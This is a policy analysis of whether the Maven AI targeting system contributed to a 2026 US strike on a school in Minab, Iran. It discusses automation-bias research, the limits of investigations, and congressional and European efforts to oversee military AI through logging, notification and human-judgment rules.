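Democrats in Congress asked about AI early on. In March, more than 120 of them wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth to ask how far the military had used it in its strikes on Iran, and whether the Pentagon would investigate Minab as a possible war crime. Senate Democrats also asked whether AI had helped select the target. As the minority party, the Democrats could not compel an answer.

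On 13 July more than two dozen Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation within a week. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that they also wanted a briefing for Congress, an unclassified version for the public and a plan to prevent it from happening again. The senators noted that, if the Iranian toll of more than 175 is right, the strike would be the American military's worst civilian casualty incident since it bombed a shelter in Iraq in 1991 and killed over 400 people. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was "ongoing".

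By then the investigators had apparently done most of their work. The Pentagon had given the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, whose team interviewed service members involved in the strike. CNN's sources said the team submitted its findings in April, but officials wanted to look further into mistakes going back years. Central Command had "locked down" the interviews so that only a few officers could read them.

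Central Command had also not requested the full assessment that the Defense Intelligence Agency usually makes after an important strike, in which analysts study all the available imagery and intelligence. One source said the agency could not do this while the independent inquiry was under way. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025. After the 12-day war that month, an assessment by the agency had undermined Trump's claim that American bombs had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and the agency's director lost his job.

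Representative Jason Crow, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth on 13 October to ask when the report would be released. Two days later Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November, as did Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The report had been nearly finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a date. The election is now over, so if it was the reason for the delay, it no longer applies.

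Brest (2026) reports in *Pentagon inspector general leading oversight of Iran war* that the inspectors general of the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Agency for International Development began a joint review of the war in June. The review may offer another way to get an answer, but it covers the whole war and may not examine how Maven handled one building.

### Scoring the accounts

The four questions show how little of this reporting is about AI.

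| Account | Was AI used? | At which step? | What checking did people do? | Did AI change what was struck? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old imagery (The New York Times) | No answer | No answer | They relied on old pictures | No answer |
| Human error (Albergotti) | In the campaign, but not the cause here | Perhaps a late check by computer vision | Normal procedure only | Probably not, by inference |
| The lost note (Los Angeles Times) | No answer for this site | No answer | Several reviews; optional vetting uncertain | No answer |
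| Ignored warnings (CNN) | No answer | No answer | Commanders chose speed | No answer |
| Maven's recommendation (Bloomberg) | Yes | Proposing sites for the first day | Some staff trusted Maven too much; no civilian-harm review | Suggested, but not shown |
| UN mission | No known finding | No known finding | Less than was feasible | No known finding |

Only Bloomberg's sources answer the first two questions for this strike, and they are anonymous people describing a report that outsiders can't read. They also told the public something about checking, but "too much confidence" describes an attitude, and an investigator would want to know what the reviewers did. The criticism would be supported if someone opened the file for two minutes and looked only at Maven's map, but if someone spent an hour comparing the database with old imagery, the problem was mainly the evidence they had.

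On the fourth question, the published accounts offer only suggestions, and even a full release of the Pentagon's findings might not settle it.

### Why the blame does not divide

Suppose the school would not have been hit if someone had corrected the database, if Maven had left the site out, or if a reviewer had searched the web for five minutes. Then each of these failures was necessary for the strike, and preventing any one of them would have prevented all the deaths. Shares of responsibility would therefore not add up to 100 per cent, and it makes no sense to say that the software was responsible for a third of the deaths.

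This is why an official can say that old data caused the strike, a critic can say that reliance on AI did, and both can be right. Each has picked one of several necessary conditions, and people tend to pick the one they would most like to change. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Some targeting experts told the newspaper that more automation would help, such as a program that checks every target against Google Maps and sends anything odd to a person.

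Planners may also have put the compound on the first day's list years ago. If so, they would have struck it even without Maven's recommendation, as with the van if an informant had also named it. The planning files from before the war would probably show whether the compound was already listed.

Maven may also have contributed by increasing the number of strikes people had to review. According to Bloomberg, it cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. If commanders responded by planning more strikes, and a rushed reviewer missed the school, then the software helped cause that human error. The record of a single strike can't show this, so an investigator would have to compare workloads across the whole campaign.

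Speed could also have affected the death toll without changing the list of targets. The children were in the building because the war had started that morning and their parents had not yet reached them. Had the same missiles arrived a day later, the school would presumably have been empty. So even if American forces would eventually have struck the site anyway, it matters whether Maven allowed them to do so on the first morning instead of the third or fourth day. Maven may not have changed the timing, since a fixed site next to a missile base is an obvious early target.

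### Running the decision again

To find out whether Maven made a difference, someone would have to repeat the decision without it. It would be easier to rerun the software, as an inspector could for the van. Given the version of Maven, the settings and the data in use at the time, investigators could run it once with the site labelled as an IRGC facility and once with the correct label. If the school dropped off the list in the second run, which seems very likely, the old label had produced the recommendation. But both runs would use Maven, so the comparison would show only the effect of the data.

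Taking Maven away is harder, because people would have to do its work instead. The officers who planned the strike can't redo the planning, because everyone now knows what the building was. Investigators would need planners who didn't recognise the case, and a set of similar former military sites that have since become schools, clinics or warehouses. They would randomly assign planners to work with or without Maven's recommendations, and count how often each group approved a site it should have rejected.

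Call the rate of wrong approvals *p₁* with the software and *p₀* without it. The share of the wrong approvals made with Maven that would not have happened without it is then

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Suppose that planners with Maven wrongly approved 30 of 50 such sites, and those without it wrongly approved 20 of 50. The rates would be 0.6 and 0.4, so the share would be (0.6 − 0.4) / 0.6, or a third. This assumes that Maven never prevented an error. If it sometimes did, the true share is higher, because the errors it prevented offset some of those it caused when the two rates are compared.

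Fifty judgements in each group are also too few. Allowing only for chance, the true difference between the rates could be anything from almost nothing to 39 percentage points. Several hundred would give a much clearer answer, but it would still be about sites like Minab in general. A one in three probability that the software made the difference would not establish whether it did so on 28 February.

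The investigators would also have to decide what "without the AI" means. It could mean the same small staff with the same deadline but no Maven, who might have checked each site just as badly or struck far fewer of them. It could also mean a staff of 2,000, like that of the targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war, which might have included someone who had read the analyst's note. The first comparison is more useful for explaining the strike, while the second is more useful to a legislature deciding whether to replace people with software. The investigators should report both, because the results could well differ.

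### Cadets and aircraft

Bloomberg reported that staff trusted Maven too much, which sounds like automation bias, a problem psychologists have studied for decades. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task. All the students had the same instruments, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it missed the event 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for those without it.

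Few researchers have tested soldiers, but *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of a similar group, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compares the cadets with 702 members of the public from an earlier survey in nine countries, and restricts the public sample to people aged 25 or under who had been to university so that it resembles the cadets.

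The participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They learned to look at the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail, and practised on five pictures. Then they judged ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. After each answer, they usually received advice and could change their minds. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and said its testing and training had been extensive or were still under way. They also randomly varied whether the advice was right.

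The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public. In the study's summary figures, they switched after 14 per cent of recommendations and the public after 23 per cent. In its comparison of conditions, where all the rates are lower, the figures are 6.5 and 11.6 per cent. Whether the advice came from an AI (6.5 per cent) or a person (6.1 per cent) made no significant difference to the cadets. But they switched almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser (8.5 per cent) as for one still in testing (4.6 per cent), while the matched public switched at nearly the same rate for both.

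The researchers then looked at the easier pictures, in which participants could see everything they needed. Members of the public switched from their own answer to an AI's wrong one in 9 per cent of these trials. If that figure is a share of all the trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right, the rate when the AI was wrong would be roughly double. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to such errors, perhaps because of their training, though they acknowledge they can't prove training is the reason.

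Skill may explain much of the difference. In the practice round, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent, which is about what guessing would produce with two possible answers. People who are guessing have more reason to take advice than people who know the answer. The researchers say they controlled for individual differences, but no adjustment can fully correct for comparing people who could do the task with people who mostly could not.

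Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response to testing as a sign of well-calibrated trust, because tested systems usually are more reliable in real life. But it can also be seen as misplaced trust, because the well-tested adviser in the experiment was wrong just as often as the other. The cadets gave more weight to its advice because of a sentence about testing, when the evidence they needed was often in the picture. Maven had a strong reputation by February 2026, and reviewers may have trusted its recommendations for a similar reason. The paper also cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. If nearly every IRGC site Maven recommended was real, reviewers had little practice in spotting one that wasn't.

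Distrusting software can also be deadly. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output. A rule requiring reviewers to ignore software would therefore cause some errors while preventing others.

None of these experiments can show whether automation bias killed the children in Minab. They measure how often a group of people makes an error, and a 9 per cent rate doesn't show whether a particular reviewer made it. The participants were also cadets and students, and nothing happened to anyone if they chose wrongly. The cadets received bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course grade. The time pressure was, however, comparable with the 20-second check that an Israeli officer described for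 Lavender, although Kahn and colleagues believe the reports of such hurried checks were probably incorrect.

The bigger difference is where the contrary evidence was. In the aircraft test it was on the screen, and participants had given their own answer before receiving any advice. In Minab the database and Maven apparently agreed, and the evidence against them was in recent satellite pictures, on the school's website and in an analyst's forgotten note. A reviewer who saw none of this failed to look for evidence, as people also did long before AI, rather than accepting a machine's output despite it. The commanders who reportedly dismissed warnings about old data had seen some of the contrary evidence, but the warnings were about the intelligence, and it is not known whether Maven influenced their decision.

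Central Command could run a more relevant test. In an exercise, it could add some sites with outdated labels to a target list, give reviewers the tools and time they have in a real campaign, and see how many of those sites they catch with and without Maven's recommendations. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command tightened its procedures after the strike and began to use more AI to verify intelligence, which gives it another reason to run the test. The new checks might well have caught the school, but they also give busy reviewers another AI output that they might accept without checking.

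## Does finding out lead to control?

Even if the Pentagon published its Minab report and confirmed everything Bloomberg's sources said, nobody would have to change how they choose targets. Lasting change would require a new rule that officials kept following after the public lost interest. People who have studied earlier scandals disagree about how often that happens.

In *Power and Constraint* (2012), Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, argues that reporters, judges, inspectors general and lawyers forced the Bush administration to change or drop its most extreme counterterrorism programmes. As a Justice Department official, he had withdrawn some of the secret legal opinions behind the administration's interrogations. Samuel Moyn, a historian and law professor at Yale, is less optimistic. In *Humane* (2021), he argues that rules which made American warfare less cruel also made it easier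 to continue, because fewer people objected to it.

Goldsmith and Moyn disagree less about the facts than one might expect. Goldsmith accepts that scrutiny gave the surviving programmes a firmer legal basis, and he thinks this helps explain why President Obama kept so many of them. He counts that as success, whereas a sceptic sees a scandal that ended with the programmes officially permitted. It is easier to establish which rules followed each exposure, and how long they lasted, than to settle whether the outcome was a success.

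### Committees and a secret court

The reforms of the 1970s have lasted longest. The two intelligence committees that Congress created after the Church Committee's inquiry still exist. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 is also still in force, and it requires the government to get an order from a secret court before it wiretaps people inside the United States for foreign intelligence.

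Judges on the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court often demand changes before they approve an application, so the court is stricter than its rejection rate suggests. It rejected only 11 of roughly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012, which critics cite as proof that it approves anything. But Reggie Walton, then its presiding judge, reported in 2013 that about a quarter of applications over three months had changed substantially during review.

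In October 2001, 23 years after Congress passed the act, President Bush secretly authorised the NSA to bypass it. The New York Times exposed part of the programme in 2005, and in 2008 Congress legalised much of the surveillance and protected the phone companies that had helped from lawsuits. This is the sceptics' best example, but the 2008 law also required the secret court to review the programme's rules every year. It set an expiry date for the new powers too, so Congress has had to debate them again several times. Under Bush's original order, only the executive could have stopped the programme.

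President Ford's 1976 executive order banning political assassination has also lasted, in a revised form. It survived partly because later administrations decided that killing an enemy fighter, or someone about to attack, did not count as assassination, and on that reading none of the drone strikes broke the ban.

### The phone records

Snowden's leaks led to the USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015. It ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The phone companies kept the records, and the agency could request those linked to a particular suspect. The act also required the government to publish yearly statistics and to review important secret court rulings for release.

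Congress might not have acted without a deadline. The law officials had relied on for the bulk collection was due to expire on 1 June, so members who wanted to keep any of it had to vote for a bill.

The statistics soon showed that the new system was still very large. In 2017 the NSA collected 534 million call records under orders that covered only 40 targets. The next year it deleted everything it had collected under the system, because the companies had sent some records it had no right to receive. It then stopped using the system, and the legal authority lapsed in March 2020. The privacy board found that the system cost about $100 million and produced unique information only twice.

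This case is good evidence for the view that finding out leads to control. The government is not known to have resumed the bulk collection, and the replacement ended after about five years, though probably more because of its poor results than because of public pressure.

### Drone rules and casualty figures

President Obama announced a stricter drone policy in May 2013, after years of reporting on civilian deaths. It allowed strikes outside active war zones only if there was "near certainty" that no civilians would be killed or injured and the target posed a continuing, imminent threat to Americans. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Obama had secretly exempted the CIA from the imminent-threat requirement in Pakistan. The number of strikes there had begun to fall before the policy, so it is hard to say how many lives the policy saved. President Trump replaced it in October 2017,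 President Biden tightened the rules again in 2022, and Trump loosened them again in 2025.

In July 2016 Obama also ordered the government to publish annual figures for how many strikes it had carried out outside war zones and how many people those strikes had killed. The order covered the CIA as well as the military. Officials published figures for 2016 shortly before Obama left office, but the Trump administration missed the deadline for the 2017 figures and revoked the requirement in March 2019.

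Congress had meanwhile passed its own law, in December 2017, requiring the Pentagon to report every year on civilians killed in its operations. The Pentagon's August 2026 report on civilian deaths in Yemen was apparently made under that law. The president's requirement covered similar information and began within 18 months of the law, but it lasted less than three years, while the law has been in force for almost nine. However, the law does not cover the CIA, so the 2019 revocation ended regular public figures for the more secret strikes.

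### The civilian harm programme

Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, ordered a plan to reduce civilian harm in January 2022, five months after the Kabul strike and a few weeks after The New York Times published Azmat Khan's findings. The plan, published that August, required the armed forces to counter confirmation bias in targeting and to keep reports of civilian harm in a standard form. It also created a centre of experts on protecting civilians, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022.

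The programme was designed to address the human mistakes Khan had found, but it would also have been suitable for overseeing AI targeting. A standard record of each case could have included whether software had identified the target.

The cuts began in early 2025, about two and a half years into the programme. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes the programme's resources as drastically reduced, although its legal and policy framework remains intact on paper. The law has not protected the staff, but the inspector general used it as a standard for judging the department in May 2026.

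These cases suggest that rules made by Congress usually last longer than those made by presidents or defense secretaries, who can change their predecessors' orders with a signature. There are too few cases to be certain, and Ford's ban is an exception. A law also does little without funding for staff to carry it out.

### The bills of 2026

In May and June 2026 senators introduced half a dozen bills on military AI, most of them written by Democrats. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would do the most for congressional oversight. It would treat "target recommendation for lethal operations" as a high-consequence use of AI, which a very senior official would have to approve in writing. Before approving it, the official would have to make sure the system kept logs good enough for an investigation.

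The Pentagon would also have to notify the Senate and House Armed Services committees 15 days before it first used a new category of such software, and identify the people accountable for it. In extraordinary circumstances, it could wait until 48 hours after first use. This partly answers Faiza Patel's objection that Congress cannot receive a notice for each of a program's thousands of outputs. But the committees would learn nothing about individual strikes from one notice per category, and the Pentagon might argue that it did not have to notify them about Maven because it was already using it.

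Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* would require the military to keep records of targeting decisions. Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would make a named commander answer for each attack or type of attack.

The Senate Armed Services Committee put some of these ideas into its version of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. According to Arms Control Today, section 1647 largely follows a bill by the Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons and borrows substantially from Kelly's, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The section applies to autonomous weapons and some targeting software, according to the full text on Bill Sponsor. The House bill has two shorter provisions, both championed by Sara Jacobs, a Democrat.

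| Provision | What the Pentagon would have to do | Who would get the information |
|---|---|---|
| Senate 1647, records | Keep data on target selection, the system's "decision logic" and operators' actions | The Pentagon |
| Senate 1647, reviews | Have senior officials verify a system before development and again before use; each approval lasts three years | The Pentagon |
| Senate 1647, incidents | Collect failures, near misses and cases where AI chose a target against the commander's intent | The Pentagon |
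| Senate 1647, annual report | Report on how it administers the section, until 2037 | The congressional defence committees |
| Senate 1653 | Write regulations that keep every use of force under an accountable human chain of command | Mainly assigns responsibility |
| House 1502 | Set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities | The Pentagon |
| House 1524 | Extend Directive 3000.09 to software that recommends targets, with rules on testing, training and audits | Depends on the new directive |

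The public would get very little of this directly. Section 1647 does not specify what the annual report must contain, so a few pages on training courses might satisfy the requirement. A duty to keep records would still help inspectors general and committees, who can already demand records but may find that none exist.

Section 1524 is weaker than Section 1647, which would put its requirements directly into federal law. Section 1524 would leave the details to the Pentagon, which could later rewrite its own directive as long as it still covered what Congress had required.

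### Stuck in Congress

None of these provisions is law yet. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran. Adam Smith said that members who supported "anything in the defense area" were in effect supporting the war. Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version the week before for the same reason, even though it contained AI rules their own colleagues had written.

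POGO (2026), a watchdog group in Washington, wrote in September that the vote to bring the Senate bill to the floor had failed by 50 to 46 (such votes usually need 60 in favour). It thought negotiators from the two chambers might work from the committee's version. In October the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), was still urging Congress to include strong rules. In November a summary of the Senate's defence spending bill still cited the committee's version (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Defense, 2027*). No compromise text appears to have been published by 5 December, so nobody outside the negotiations can say which of the four sections will survive.

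Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than six decades, often in December. If it does not finish this one by 3 January, when the new Congress begins, both versions lapse and the Democrats will have to start again. Trump may also refuse to sign. Lee reported that the president had promised to sign nothing else until Congress sent him the SAVE America Act, which would tighten identification rules for voters. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode the veto. An override needs two-thirds of both chambers, far more support than a 216 to 212 vote, although compromise versions usually attract more votes.

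### What the provisions would reveal about the van

If section 1647 had been in force when the missile hit the van outside the warehouse, and if it had covered the software, the military would have had to keep a record that AI had been used. It would then have been hard for Central Command to say it had "no way of knowing", as it did about the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

The record might still leave out the most important steps. Section 1647 covers AI that helps to validate a potential target (confirm that it meets the legal and military criteria), decide whether to attack it, track it during an attack or work out how to hit it. In the van's case, the translation, detection and ranking all came before validation, so Pentagon lawyers could argue that none of them was covered. Just Security similarly criticizes all the Senate bills for concentrating on the final decision when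 AI can introduce errors much earlier. The House provision is broader here because it names operational planning and target development.

Section 1647 also exempts "systems that are not weapon systems", and almost the same wording may keep Maven outside the current directive. The exemption appears in a list of autonomous weapons, where it makes little sense, and it seems to contradict the clause that covers targeting software. The negotiators could fix this with one sentence. If they don't, officials who want to exempt Maven could cite this wording.

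The records must include "human operator actions" in enough detail for a later review. That could mean recording when the analyst opened and closed the file, or just the click that accepted the van. The requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", and it does not prevent anyone from altering the record later.

Another part of the Senate bill is more useful for finding out whether AI changed what was struck. Section 1649 orders a study of how AI affects soldiers' skills and suggests controlled experiments that compare their performance with and without AI. The study must consider overreliance on a system and misplaced confidence in its output, and the section's definition of AI-enabled systems includes decision support. The first report to Congress would be due a year after the bill became law. The section does not require an experiment on target approval, but researchers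 could use it to run one like the test with schools and former military sites.

Section 1650 might help with the mistranslated call, because it would require suppliers to attach sources to the text and images their AI produces, including translations. Part of its purpose is to identify foreign propaganda, but an inspector could also use the source attached to a translation to find the original recording.

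The incident repository would probably cover a case like Minab, because the commanders did not intend to hit a school. Staff would analyse the failure and share the lessons inside the department, but the families would learn nothing unless someone decided to tell them. Just Security adds that none of the Senate bills systematically requires a civilian harm assessment that covers AI. Airwars found the same gap in the military's existing assessments.

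### What counts as "appropriate" judgment

Patel's complaint that Directive 3000.09 does not define "appropriate" human judgment applies to section 1647 too. The section sorts systems into two levels by how dangerous they are, without specifying what a person must do. Neither level sets a minimum time for review or requires a second source. Weapons that could endanger people if they fail are in Level 2 and need fuller testing. For targeting software, Level 2 covers programs that use certain protected personal data or whose failure would severely affect the mission, so a program that often mistook foreign civilians for fighters would not clearly qualify.

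The Pentagon's testing office would have to make sure these systems work in realistic conditions. Arms Control Today notes that the administration's budget request would cut the office's funds by two-thirds.

The vague wording has a reasonable defence. The American government told other states in 2018 that "appropriate" was deliberately flexible because the right amount of human judgment depends on the weapon and the situation. An officer defending a ship against an incoming missile has seconds to decide, while planners can spend weeks studying a building. A law that required ten minutes of review for every target could stop the officer from firing in time and still require too little review for the building.

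Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general and former chief information officer of the service, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum". But he wanted to avoid limits that would waste useful technology, and expected the challenge would be to loosen the rules in time as the software improved. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that new rules might be necessary because conventional planning involves many people with different expertise who check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI reached its plan.

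The need for flexibility is a good reason not to write a number of minutes into law, but it doesn't justify leaving the time people took unrecorded, since keeping a record doesn't slow anyone down much. The log would show that the officer on the ship took six seconds, and a reviewer would understand why.

Waivers raise a similar problem. Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would ban autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment, but would let the defense secretary waive the ban in "extraordinary circumstances". The secretary would have to show that the system made no more errors than trained people doing similar work. The Reed-Coons bill would exempt some closely supervised weapons that the secretary judged safer and more reliable than the alternatives, if Congress was told and did not object. The Senate committee kept a ban like Slotkin's and dropped the waiver,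 which Just Security considers an improvement.

Section 1647 may be less of an improvement than it looks. Under its final clause, nothing in the section should prevent the rapid deployment of AI in a crisis, conflict or war, which is when armed forces most need targeting software. Officials could read that clause as a general waiver that requires no error test and no notice to Congress. Slotkin's waiver would at least require the Pentagon to compare the system's error rate with that of people.

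The same clause describes the section as temporary, until the technology needs less direct oversight, but sets no end date and no test for when that has happened. In 2015 the phone records law was about to expire, so those who wanted to keep the surveillance powers had to win a vote. Section 1647 would stay in force until Congress repealed it, but officials who found it inconvenient could say that it was only ever meant to be temporary.

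### The exemptions in Europe

Europe has stricter general rules on AI than the United States, but they mostly don't apply to targeting. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company operates them. One reason is that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. If a police force later used the same software to investigate ordinary crime, the act would apply.

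The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention does not cover national defence. Governments also need not apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions.

The excluded rules would help an investigator. For high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the AI Act requires automatic logs, which the employer will have to keep, and human supervisors who understand the danger of automation bias. The act won't require the Polish army to keep logs when it uses Maven to rank targets, so any requirement to keep records would have to come from Polish law or the contract with Palantir.
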